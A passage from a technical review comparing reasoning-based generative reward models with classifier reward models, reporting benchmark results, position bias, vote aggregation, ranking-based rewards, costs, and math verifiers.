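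Chen and colleagues illustrate the benefit of distillation with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One response listed eleven symptoms without explanation, and the other explained seven. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone wrote a rubric of relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity, and chose the longer list. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and chose the explained list, partly on the grounds that "vision loss" is not typical of the disease. That reason is questionable, since sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, but the training reward would not have penalized it.

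In *Reward Reasoning Model*, Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research trained their judges, called RRMs, by GRPO alone, without example judgments. They used about 420,000 pairs, sampling sixteen judgments per pair. GPT-4o labeled some of the pairs, and another 180,000 of them matched correct with incorrect responses to questions with known answers. The RRMs started from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained on long reasoning written by its R1 model. RRM therefore tests whether a model that can already reason about problems can learn to judge without being shown how.

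### Voting over several judgments

A classifier always gives the same response the same score, but a reasoning judge can write a different judgment each time. Combining several judgments can cancel some of their errors.

DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores from several judgments. Suppose three judgments score response A at 7, 6 and 8, and response B at 7, 7 and 5. One judgment is a tie, one favors B and one favors A, so a vote on the verdicts would end in a tie. The totals are 21 and 19, which favors A. Adding scores also gives finer distinctions, since 32 judgments on a ten-point scale can produce totals from 32 to 320. The researchers shuffled the order of the responses before each judgment.

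DeepSeek-GRM's overall score is the average of its results on four measures. These are RewardBench, RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of situation, and two scores from PPE, one for agreement with human votes and one for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. With one sampled judgment, the average was 67.9. It rose to 70.6 with eight judgments and 71.0 with 32, so most of the gain came from the first eight.

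A plain sum counts good and bad judgments equally, so Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a classifier, which they call a meta reward model, to predict whether a judgment agrees with the label. Of 32 judgments, adding up only the 16 it ranked highest raised the average to 72.8. Using only the top-ranked one gave 71.5, so the classifier is better at removing bad judgments than at finding the best one.

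Combining several verdicts helped J1 much more when it scored responses one at a time (pointwise) than when it compared them in pairs. For the 70-billion-parameter version, a majority vote over 32 pairwise verdicts raised accuracy on PPE only from 69.6 to 70.4. When Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 scores from a pointwise version, accuracy rose from 57.8 to 70.0. Two responses often get the same score when each is scored only once, and averaging breaks most of those ties.

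One long judgment can work better than many short ones. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write either short explanations or long reasoning. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model notices small errors and ignores style, one long judgment scored 75.1 using about 1,800 tokens, while a majority vote of sixteen short judgments scored 68.6 using about 6,300 tokens in total.

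With more than two responses, a pairwise judge needs a way to combine its comparisons. Guo and colleagues tried a knockout tournament, which finds a winner among eight responses in seven comparisons, and Elo ratings from chess, which can use all 28 possible comparisons. On competition math, the larger RRM's choices were correct 90.0% of the time with the tournament and 90.3% with Elo. A perfect judge would have reached 91.7%, because some groups contained no correct response. The tournament is clearly the better choice for best-of-n selection, since it is nearly as accurate with far fewer comparisons, but it doesn't produce the rating for every response that policy training requires.

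### Position bias

Pairwise judges often change their verdict when the two responses swap places. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this position bias because they usually show each pair in only one order. A judge that always picks the first response would score about 50% on such a test but would never be right in both orders, while random guessing would be right in both orders a quarter of the time.

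Whitehouse and colleagues measured the problem on the part of PPE that compares correct answers with incorrect ones. Their untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama judge was right 54.7% of the time with the answers in one order and 54.1% in the other, but right in both orders only 30.2% of the time. They then compared several remedies.

| 8-billion-parameter judge | Right in both orders (%) | Verdict flips or scores tie (%) |
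|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, untrained | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| Pairwise J1, each pair in one random order | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Pairwise J1, each pair in both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Pairwise J1, reward for consistency | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Pointwise, untrained | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| Pointwise J1 | 53.8 | 9.4 |

Showing the judge both orders during training made almost no difference on this benchmark, though it helped more on another. Each order was still rewarded separately, so a judge that was right in only one order received half the available reward. The consistency reward was given only when the judge was right in both orders. It reduced flips by about eight points, while ordinary accuracy stayed almost the same.

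Pointwise judging removes position bias because the judge sees only one response at a time. However, the training data contain only preferences, not correct scores. J1 therefore has the judge score the two responses separately, from 0 to 10, and rewards the judgments if the preferred response scored higher. This is similar to training a classifier with the Bradley-Terry loss, except that the judge writes its reasoning and the reward ignores the size of the gap between the scores.

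A pointwise judge can still give both responses the same score. In policy training, a tie is probably less harmful than a flip, because a tie favors neither response while a biased verdict can favor the worse one. The pointwise judge's advantage was smaller at 70 billion parameters, where it was right in both orders 65.0% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the pairwise judge. Reading the responses side by side also has benefits. When Whitehouse and colleagues had a pairwise judge write scores, its scores for good and bad responses were further apart than the pointwise judge's.

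### What the reasoning adds

In one of the most direct tests of reasoning, Guo and colleagues trained a second set of judges, DirectJudge, on the same data and from the same base models as RRM, but with no reasoning before the verdict. The scores below are percentages on RewardBench, whose reasoning category consists of math and code.

| RewardBench category | DirectJudge-32B | RRM-32B | DirectJudge-7B | RRM-7B |
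|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy chat | 96.1 | 94.7 | 86.0 | 87.7 |
| Hard chat | 85.1 | 81.1 | 69.7 | 70.4 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 90.7 | 85.5 | 80.7 |
| Reasoning | 90.9 | 98.3 | 79.5 | 90.0 |
| Overall | 90.4 | 91.2 | 80.2 | 82.2 |

The overall scores are close because large differences in individual categories cancel out. At both sizes, reasoning made the judge far better at math and code. Results in RewardBench's other categories were mixed. The larger RRM was four points worse than DirectJudge on hard chat, and the smaller one was almost five points worse on safety. The hard chat category has only 456 pairs, so four points is about 18 pairs. Reasoning seems to help when the judge can check an answer. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter classifier scored 94.3 overall, higher than any of these four judges, though it had a different base model and training data.

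Guo and colleagues don't say whether they trained DirectJudge with supervised learning or reinforcement learning. If they used supervised learning, some of the gap could come from the training method.

The RM-R1 experiments separate the two more clearly. Chen and colleagues trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 9,000 or so examples, one on the verdicts alone and the other on the verdicts with the distilled reasoning. Before any reinforcement learning, the verdict-only judge averaged 76.6 across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, and the reasoning judge averaged 79.2. Training the verdict-only judge on the full dataset, about eight times as large, raised its score only to 77.4. But the reasoning came from stronger models, so the 2.6-point gap includes whatever the judge learned about good answers from their explanations.

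Most of that gap came from RMB, where the reasoning judge led by 5.1 points. On RewardBench the two differed by only 0.2 points, so that benchmark alone would have shown almost no benefit from reasoning. RMB consists largely of everyday requests and safety cases, so the result conflicts with the idea that reasoning helps only with math and code. However, this judge had learned from good examples how to reason about such requests, and RRM had not.

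How RM-R1 compares with the best classifier also depends on the benchmark. The best version of RM-R1 averaged 81.5 on the three benchmarks, against 78.8 for the strongest classifier tested, the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM.

| Benchmark | INF-ORM classifier | Best RM-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 90.9 |
| RM-Bench | 70.9 | 83.9 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 69.8 |
| Average | 78.8 | 81.5 |

RM-R1's lead comes entirely from RM-Bench, and it trails on the other two benchmarks. The biggest differences on RM-Bench are again in math (91.8 against 65.6) and code (74.1 against 56.8). Misleading style also affects RM-R1's judgments less. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the worse response has more elaborate formatting, RM-R1 got 76.7% right, while INF-ORM got only 44.8%, which is worse than chance. These results are encouraging, but they measure only accuracy on a fixed benchmark.

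Much of the math advantage depends on the base model. The best RM-R1 model started from a Qwen model that had learned from 800,000 examples of R1's output. The version built on an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, with only the 8,700 distilled judgments, scored 80.2 on RM-Bench math instead of 91.8, but it scored higher than the other model on RMB, at 73.0. A judge that solves the problem first is limited by the quality of its own solutions, so a stronger problem solver should make a better judge of math, but not necessarily of conversation.

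Think-RM compares its reasoning judge with a classifier built from the same model and the same 6,000 human preferences. After supervised training on long reasoning, but before any reinforcement learning, the judge scored 85.4 on RewardBench and 75.2 on RM-Bench, while the classifier scored 78.1 and 68.3. On new pairs from HelpSteer2, the dataset both had learned from, the classifier was slightly ahead, at 75.6 against 74.9. With so little data, reasoning improved the judge's results on unfamiliar material but not on familiar material.

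DeepSeek-GRM shows that a reward model that reasons can still be worse than a classifier at recognizing correct answers. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a classifier from the same Gemma model with compatible data. The classifier scored 66.7 on PPE's correctness pairs, compared with 59.8 for DeepSeek-GRM, but 57.9 on RMB, compared with 69.0. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek-GRM did worse on correctness because it needed stronger reasoning skills to examine the responses thoroughly. This fits RM-R1's dependence on its base model, and it means that a judge that writes critiques still needs to be able to solve the problem.

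### What the reinforcement learning adds

To measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone, the comparison has to start with a judge that already reasons. Three of the teams tested judges that had already learned from written examples, just before and just after reinforcement learning.

| Judge | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | RewardBench | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | RMB | 67.0 | 69.0 |
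| DeepSeek-GRM | PPE, human votes | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | PPE, correctness | 59.6 | 59.8 |
| RM-R1, ordinary Qwen 32B | RewardBench | 89.0 | 91.4 |
| RM-R1, ordinary Qwen 32B | RM-Bench | 76.3 | 79.1 |
| RM-R1, ordinary Qwen 32B | RMB | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| Think-RM | HelpSteer2 | 74.9 | 81.5 |
| Think-RM | RewardBench | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Think-RM | RM-Bench | 75.2 | 75.1 |

Most of the gains are between one and three points. The exception is Think-RM, whose accuracy rose by almost seven points on HelpSteer2 pairs, which come from the same source as its training data, but hardly changed on the two benchmarks from other sources. Some of what it learned may therefore have been the preferences of HelpSteer2's annotators rather than how to judge in general. The training also shortened Think-RM's reasoning on RM-Bench from about 3,200 tokens to 1,800, with no real loss of accuracy. Hong and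 colleagues had chosen the longest correct examples for the supervised stage, so there was plenty of repetition to remove.

RM-R1 saw 64,000 new pairs during reinforcement learning, but the extra labels alone don't seem to explain its improvement. In a rough comparison, the answer-only judge's score rose by only 0.8 when it trained on the full dataset, while RM-R1's average rose by 2.0. When Chen and colleagues instead gave the distilled judge more supervised training on verdicts alone, its average fell from 79.2 to 77.8.

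DeepSeek-GRM's gain from reinforcement learning depended on how the researchers used the judge. When it wrote its single most likely judgment, the training raised its average over the four measures from 68.8 to 69.9. The training barely changed the average for one randomly sampled judgment, from 67.8 to 67.9, but raised it from 69.3 to 70.6 with voting over eight samples. Teaching the judge to write principles mattered more than reinforcement learning, since leaving principles out of the full recipe lowered the average by 2.4 points.

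Reinforcement learning has a larger effect on models that have not been trained on example judgments. Without that training, it raised DeepSeek-GRM's average score from 66.1 to 68.7, almost exactly the score from training on the examples alone. Using both methods gave 69.9, so their gains partly overlap.

Chen and colleagues found something similar when they built RM-R1 step by step and tested it on RewardBench. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model they started from scored 85.8. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 89.5. Adding rubrics to the prompt then raised it to 90.1, sorting requests into chat and reasoning to 90.8, and distillation to 91.4. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it accounts for 3.7 points of the 5.6-point gain. Most of those 3.7 points came from math and code, where the score rose from 86.3 to 94.4, and hard chat, where it rose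 from 74.3 to 81.5. The easy chat score fell from 95.8 to 92.5, but distillation later restored it.

Distillation added 0.6 points, but it may matter more for keeping training stable. When a 14-billion-parameter model was trained without it, the training reward dropped sharply near the end of the run, whereas the reward rose smoothly when the model was distilled first. Each step's contribution also depends on the steps before it.

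J1 was also trained without distilled examples. On PPE, reinforcement learning raised the 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on correctness from 65.7 to 72.9, but its agreement with human votes only from 65.9 to 66.3. Better reasoning can help a judge identify a correct answer, but it cannot settle the differences in taste that affect human votes. The 8-billion-parameter judge improved by about four points on both measures, so the difference between the two gains may apply mainly to stronger models, which have less to gain from learning the basics of the task.

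Comparing J1 with EvalPlanner, an earlier Meta judge, also helps to show whether reinforcement learning trains a judge's reasoning better than other methods. EvalPlanner was trained on the same 22,000 pairs, but through two rounds of DPO on judgments collected in advance. At 8 billion parameters, J1 scored 85.7 on RewardBench against EvalPlanner's 83.0, and 59.2 against 52.8 on PPE correctness. At 70 billion, J1 led by 2.7 points on PPE correctness but scored slightly lower on RewardBench, at 93.3 against 93.8. Training on a model's own current judgments seems to help a small model more than a large one.

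### First uses as a training signal

These results mostly concern accuracy on fixed test sets, but two of the teams also trained policies on their judges' preferences. Guo and colleagues used the larger RRM to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on questions without known answers. The policy wrote eight responses to each question, RRM compared each response with four others, and the team used Elo ratings to convert the results into rewards. The policy's accuracy rose steadily on two difficult question-answering tests. The team did not repeat the training with a classifier, so the experiment shows that RRM can work as a reward but not that it works better than a classifier. In a later experiment by other researchers, RRM failed as a training signal.

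In a second test, Guo and colleagues used DPO to train another 7-billion-parameter model on preferences labeled by different judges. Its score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, rose from 18.3 to 51.9 with labels from GPT-4o, to 53.8 with labels from the smaller RRM, and to 55.4 with labels from the larger one. The confidence intervals overlap, and labels from any of the three judges produced nearly all of the improvement.

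Hong and colleagues compared policies trained with three kinds of reward model: a classifier, judges that write short explanations, and Think-RM. On AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for response length, the classifier's policy won 27.5% of comparisons, while policies trained with the short-explanation judges or Think-RM won about 32%. The classifier scored each response separately and the others compared responses in pairs, so the form of the reward may explain part of the difference. Without the length correction, one Think-RM policy won 47.2%, much more than the rest, but it also wrote the longest responses. Long reasoning had given Think-RM a lead of about seven points over the short-explanation judges on RM-Bench, but its lead was less than one point on held-out pairs from the dataset that supplied the policies' prompts. This may explain why policies trained with the two did about equally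 well after the length correction.

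## Classifiers and generative models trained on the same preferences

Most comparisons between reasoning judges and classifiers also change the training data or the base model. DirectJudge, the version of RRM without reasoning, avoided this problem, but it was a generative judge, not a classifier. When other researchers trained classifiers and generative models on identical preferences, the generative models kept part of their lead, mainly on unfamiliar kinds of pairs. However, more accurate verdicts did not necessarily make better rewards.

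### The same labels in two forms

Wang and colleagues' GRAM experiments compare a classifier with a judge that gives only its answer, without reasoning. They trained both from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. On new pairs from that collection, the classifier was right 69.3% of the time and the judge 66.8%. On RewardBench, whose pairs come from other sources, the judge did better, with 80.0% to the classifier's 74.1%. The pattern was the same with a 3-billion-parameter model.

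The researchers suggest that the classifier's task is too easy for a capable language model, which then overfits to its training data. Reading an instruction and two responses together is harder, and may force the model to learn something more general. They did not test this explanation directly.

The full GRAM method adds an earlier training stage that needs no preference labels. The model first learns to write two responses to each prompt, then learns which responses people prefer. This raised the scores to 85.1% on RewardBench and 70.4% on familiar pairs, slightly above the plain classifier. It also reduced the need for labels. GRAM trained on 3,000 labeled comparisons of summaries reached 75.6% accuracy on new ones, compared with 77.8% for a model trained on all 92,000.

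GRAM also did better in best-of-n selection, where a separate reward model scored the responses each judge picked. Scores for the baseline judges' picks began to fall once the KL divergence passed 3, which corresponds to choosing from about 54 responses. GRAM largely avoided this decline with up to 244 responses. These judges used neither reasoning nor reinforcement learning, so the generative form and the extra training stage can help without them.

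### Training the reasoning on preferences directly

Outcome-only reinforcement learning ignores how confident the model was in a correct verdict, whereas a classifier's loss accounts for it. Feng, He and colleagues (2026) try to combine the two approaches in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*. Their method, BTPO, includes the reasoning in the Bradley-Terry formula.

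The judge reads one response at a time and writes a short assessment of it. The prompt then asks whether the response is good, and a program reads the probability that the judge's next token is "Yes". The judge writes four assessments of each response, and the program averages the four probabilities. If the averages are p_chosen and p_rejected, then

P(chosen preferred) = p_chosen / (p_chosen + p_rejected)

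Suppose the four probabilities for the chosen response are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.6, and the rejected response averages 0.3. The judge then gives a probability of 67% to the correct order and 33% to the wrong one. BTPO multiplies the update by that 33%. For a pair that the judge already orders correctly with 95% probability, the multiplier would be only 5%, so training concentrates on pairs the judge still gets wrong.

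BTPO also divides the credit among the assessments. The first assessment of the chosen response receives 0.9 / 2.4, or 38%, of the credit, and the last receives only 4%. Assessments that support the chosen response become more common, and those that lead the judge to approve of the rejected response become rarer.

Feng and colleagues trained each kind of judge on the same pairs and tested it on new pairs for the same three tasks. The results below, in percent, are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

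| Judge | Helpful and harmless | Instruction following | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 67.4 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| Answer-only judge in GRAM's format | 67.1 | 50.0 | 71.9 |
| Pairwise reasoning judge, GRPO | 65.3 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| Pointwise reasoning judge, GRPO | 58.7 | 50.0 | 58.4 |
| BTPO | 72.2 | 65.2 | 84.2 |

BTPO beat the classifier on all three tasks with each of the four base models. The classifier usually came second, which fits GRAM's finding that classifiers do well on pairs like those in their training data.

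The poor results for GRPO are limited evidence about outcome-only training, because these judges had no supervised examples to start from and sometimes failed to produce a verdict in the required format. The researchers reported any accuracy below 50% as 50%. They also tested the released 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, which had learned from examples, and it got only 55.0% of the math pairs right. That is surprisingly low given how well the larger RM-R1 models judge math. The prompt may be part of the reason, since it left out detailed instructions such as rubrics.

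A test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model helps separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of training the model to reason. A classifier scored 77.2% on math, and 78.1% when it could also read assessments written by the untrained Llama model. BTPO, which also trains the model to write the assessments, scored 81.6%. The other two tasks showed smaller gains, so reasoning helped mainly after the model had been trained to do it. Without the weighting by error, BTPO's math score fell to 62.1%.

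The team did not use BTPO to train a policy.

### How far better data takes a classifier

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, kept the ordinary Bradley-Terry classifier and focused on its training data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and selected 26 million for training. The models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

People first labeled a small set of pairs, using search engines and language models to check facts and code. Language models then labeled more pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. The team trained a classifier on these labels, found the human-labeled pairs it got wrong, and collected more pairs like them for the next round. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. Reward models and language models then filtered the remaining millions without further human labeling.

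Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the starting set barely changed the classifier's accuracy. But about 290,000 selected pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter classifier to beat the best earlier open classifier, which had 70 billion parameters. In a smaller test of the first round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, while filtering by people added 2.3 points.

The best classifier trained on the 26 million pairs started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It scored 92.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 83.9 for the best RM-R1 and 82.7 for the larger J1. On the benchmark's hard comparisons, whose formatting had misled earlier classifiers, it scored 86.5, ten points above RM-R1. The earlier classifiers apparently failed because of their training data rather than their design.

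Liu and colleagues did not train a reasoning judge on the same pairs, so their result doesn't show that reasoning is unnecessary. Reasoning models helped to label the data, so the classifier may have learned to reproduce, with little compute, many conclusions that those models reached by reasoning.

Better classifiers also led to better policies. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of four classifiers and averaged each policy's scores on four chat tests.

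| Classifier used as the reward | RewardBench | Average of seven reward benchmarks | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork, 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork, 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 52.3 |

Ranking the classifiers by their average score on the seven benchmarks gave the same order as ranking the policies trained with them. RewardBench scores by themselves gave a different order, with the older 27-billion-parameter model above the new 4-billion-parameter one. The policies ranked in the same order when a Llama model was trained instead. Four classifiers from one developer are a small sample, but the results suggest that a broad set of benchmarks predicts a classifier's usefulness better than a single benchmark. The experiment included no generative reward model.

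### Standings on RewardBench 2 and other tests

RewardBench is now too easy to distinguish the best reward models from one another. Its successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 cases covering factual accuracy, relevance, math, precise instructions, safety and ties. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that, outside the ties category, each case has one good response and three worse ones, so random guessing scores 25%. JudgeBench, which is smaller, tests whether a judge can recognize the correct answer to a difficult question.

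The scores below come from Liu and colleagues, except for the Fast-Slow model, which Wu and colleagues tested in 2026.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| INF-ORM classifier, 70B | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| J1, 70B | not reported | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| Fast-Slow, Qwen3 8B, reasoning | not reported | 88.2 | 72.4 |
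| Several general models voting together | 83.2 | 89.0 | 87.8 |

On RewardBench 2, the best single generative model in the 2025 comparison was LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model that judges with rubrics. It scored 82.1, two points below the Skywork classifier. An experimental Skywork model, which was also trained on some of the pairs the team had discarded, with their labels reversed, scored 86.5.

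Models that can work out the answer have an advantage on JudgeBench. OpenAI's o3-mini, a general reasoning model with no special training as a judge, scored 86.2 at its highest effort setting, against 80.0 for the Skywork classifier. o3-mini led by 14 points on logical reasoning and by 21 on code. The classifier was slightly better at math and nine points better on knowledge questions, where thinking longer may not supply a missing fact.

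These standings will have changed, because the general models in the 2025 comparison are now several generations old. Newer judges can also use tools. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge a library of rubrics, reference answers, checklists and code checkers, and the judge chooses which to use for each request. The paper reports that this judge beats ordinary language-model judges both on reward benchmarks and as a reward for training.

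Small gaps between scores from different papers mean little, since even the same model's score can vary. INF-ORM scores 75.4 on RM-Bench here but 70.9 in the RM-R1 study. The base model also affects scores. The Llama and Qwen3 versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 have the same size and training data but differ by ten points on RM-Bench.

The fairest comparison in the table is therefore between the two Qwen3 models. The Fast-Slow model leads by 5.6 points on RM-Bench but trails by one point on JudgeBench and 1.8 on the original RewardBench. It learned to judge from only 20,000 pairs, while the classifier had 26 million. Reasoning may make up for a shortage of preference data, at least when the base model can already reason.

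### From verdicts to rewards

GRPO needs a number for each response, but a pairwise judge does not directly give one. GRAM and its successor GRAM-R² both use the judge's probability of preferring the response to a reference response. GRAM-R² also generates reasoning before its verdict.

To test this method, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a classifier and a reasoning judge from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,500 human preferences. The judge ranked pairs much more accurately on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They then used each as the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter policy. On AlpacaEval 2, the policy trained with the judge beat a reference model's answers 31.4% of the time, and the policy trained with the classifier did so 30.5% of the time. AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, so a gap of one point could easily be chance.

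The dataset includes the human annotators' explanations, but only the judge was trained on them, by supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. This extra information could account for part of the judge's lead in ranking, which makes the small gap between the policies more striking.

The main problem is that a judge's probabilities become extreme once it has reasoned. If its reasoning concludes that response A is better, the next token will almost certainly be "A", so that token's probability no longer reflects how close the decision was. Wang and colleagues measured this in a pointwise judge, whose probability was below 0.1 for 42.3% of responses, above 0.9 for 46.0%, and in between for only 11.7%.

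Suppose a policy writes four responses, and the first three are all better than the reference. Their rewards might be close to 1, 1, 1 and 0, even if the first response is far better than the third. The researchers' alternative, Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC), rewards each response for its wins against the others, much as Motwani and colleagues do. If the judge ranks them consistently, the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0. GRPO then gives these advantages:

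| Response | Verdict probability | Advantage | Wins | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.58 | 3 | 1.34 |
| Second | 1 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Third | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Worst | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

Training with verdict probabilities makes the three best responses more likely by the same amount, while training with win counts favors the best response and makes the third less likely.

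Saturation is not the whole explanation. The team also tried judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, which should leave more room for intermediate probabilities. Policies trained with these judges did about as well as those trained with reasoning judges, scoring one point higher with 3-billion-parameter judges and 0.7 points lower with 8-billion-parameter ones.

### Cyclic verdicts and anchors

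A judge can contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each response then has one win, so the rewards can't separate them. RRC has the judge compare each pair several times and counts the votes. Suppose A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that goes against the fewest votes, which here is A, B, C, with 8 of the 24 votes against it.

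Checking every possible ranking would take too long for larger groups, so RRC accepts results in order from most to least one-sided, skipping any that would create a cycle. Here it accepts A over B and B over C, then discards C over A. Leaving this step out lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with 3-billion-parameter judges and 1.9 points with 8-billion-parameter ones.

The resulting rewards show the order of the responses but not how much they differ in quality. Four responses ranked by the judge always receive 3, 2, 1 and 0, even if all four are nearly the same. The paper's claim that win counts reflect differences in quality holds only loosely for a complete ranking.

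A second version of RRC compares each response with a fixed set of anchors, which a reference model wrote in advance. A response's reward is the number of anchors it beats. For example, four responses might beat 7, 6, 1 and 0 of eight anchors, which would show that the first two are close together and well ahead of the others.

The anchors stay the same, so a response's reward doesn't fall just because the policy has improved. But if the policy improves so much that every response beats every anchor, the rewards will all be equal and the policy will stop learning from them. Developers would then need stronger anchors.

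Eight or sixteen anchors gave most of the benefit. With 256, performance leveled off or fell slightly, perhaps because many of the anchors were too similar.

### Gains from ranking

Anchors and repeated voting gave the best result. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained this way scored 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for the policy trained with verdict probabilities and 33.2% for the classifier's policy. On Arena-Hard 2, the best RRC policy scored 11.2%, the verdict-probability policy 7.8%, and the classifier's policy 7.4%. RRC also beat both alternatives on AlpacaEval 2 with a Qwen policy.

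Extra computation does not seem to explain the improvement. In a test with 3-billion-parameter judges, the verdict-probability method made as many judgments as RRC. Averaging the probabilities gave a policy that scored 30.1%, and majority voting gave one that scored 32.8%, while the two versions of RRC scored 35.8% and 36.4%. Repeated comparisons with one reference can establish whether a response is better than that reference, but they provide little information about how two responses that both beat it compare with each other.

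The experiment lacks an important control. Wang and colleagues could have ranked responses by the classifier's scores, with almost no extra computation, and trained a policy on those ranks. Without that run, it is unclear how much of the 8-point lead over the classifier comes from the generative judge and how much comes from using ranks as rewards.

BTPO might have the same problem as verdict probabilities, because it also uses the probability of one token after the judge has reasoned. Averaging over several assessments should help, and training the probabilities to match human preferences might too, but the only way to find out whether these probabilities provide a useful reward is to train a policy on them.

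### What each kind costs

In tests by Wu and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Fast-Slow model took 0.12 seconds to make a single judgment when it gave its verdict in the first token, and 27 seconds, about 230 times as long, when it reasoned first. The difference in total running time is much smaller in training, because developers can process many judgments at once.

The next table shows the RRC runs with 8-billion-parameter reward models and eight responses per prompt. The number of judgments follows from the method, and Wang and colleagues report the training times for a fixed amount of hardware.

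| Reward | Judgments per prompt | Training time (hours) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier score | 8 | 8.2 | 33.2 |
| Verdict probability | 8 | 10.5 | 35.8 |
| Wins within the group | 28 | 13.2 | 38.7 |
| Anchors beaten | 64 | 10.6 | 39.4 |
| Wins within the group, 8 votes | 224 | 15.2 | 40.0 |
| Anchors beaten, 8 votes | 512 | 11.8 | 41.3 |

The best run took 44% longer than the classifier run. That is a modest increase for a gain of eight points, though the running time probably understates the extra computation. The researchers ran eight copies of the judge on eight GPUs and overlapped the judging with the policy's updates, so some of the judging added no time to the run.

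The times for anchors are also puzzling. With eight responses and eight anchors, the method needs 64 comparisons, while comparing the responses with each other needs only 28, yet the run with anchors was shorter. The paper attributes this to preparing the anchors in advance, but that saves only the work of writing them. Anchors reduce the number of comparisons only when there are fewer than about half as many anchors as responses. For example, with 64 responses, using eight anchors would take 512 comparisons instead of 2,016.

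The Fast-Slow model can save time by reasoning only about difficult pairs. It first gives a direct verdict and measures its confidence in two ways: by the gap between its probabilities for "A" and "B", and by how little probability it gives to any other token. If confidence is low on both measures, it goes on to reason. The threshold for each measure is its average value over the training pairs that the model had judged correctly.

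Across 14,632 test judgments, the model stopped after its direct verdict 38.9% of the time. Only 214 of those verdicts were wrong, and reasoning would have corrected 64 of them. Average accuracy on the three benchmarks was 84.3, about the same as when the model reasoned about every pair. Stopping early reduced token use by 22.5% and the average time per judgment from 26 seconds to 19.

On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected the direct verdict in 25.7% of cases but turned a correct verdict into a wrong one in 18.1%. A better way of deciding when to reason could therefore improve accuracy as well as speed.

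The token savings depend on how many pairs are easy. The model used 39.1% fewer tokens on RewardBench but only 6.2% fewer on JudgeBench. During policy training, a judge often compares responses from the same policy, which may be hard to tell apart, so the savings could be closer to 6.2%. Wu and colleagues tested the model only on fixed benchmarks.

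## Mathematical verifiers that reason before they grade

Reasoning has improved judges most reliably in math, where a judge can work out whether an answer is correct. Several AI developers now train their own models with verifiers that reason before grading, and some have published accuracy figures. The simpler verifiers compare a policy's final answer with the known correct answer. Others grade whole proofs, which is harder because a proof can reach a true conclusion through a false step.

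### Checking a final answer

A program that compares a policy's answer with the reference answer may reject a correct one written in a different form, such as (a + 2)(a − 2) instead of a² − 4. In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI built two reward models to make this comparison. Both read the question, the reference answer and the policy's response.

The team fine-tuned two verifiers, each on about 800,000 examples. One was a classifier that gave a single score for correctness. The other was a language model, trained on examples with written reasoning, that worked through the comparison before giving its verdict. In manual spot checks, the classifier was right about 84.4% of the time and the reasoning model 98.5%. The team used the reasoning model as the reward.

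This comparison is unusual for a production project because it includes a classifier trained on a similar amount of data. Du and colleagues don't report how many responses the spot checks covered, though, and an example with written reasoning contains more information than a bare label. They describe only supervised training for the verifier, so reinforcement learning doesn't explain the 14-point gap. They also didn't train a policy with the classifier, which would have shown how much the extra accuracy helped.

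ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) compared two verifiers, neither of them a classifier. The first was a language model that followed human-written principles and answered "YES" if the policy's answer was equivalent to the reference and "NO" otherwise. The second reasoned before answering, and ByteDance trained it by reinforcement learning alongside ordinary math problems.

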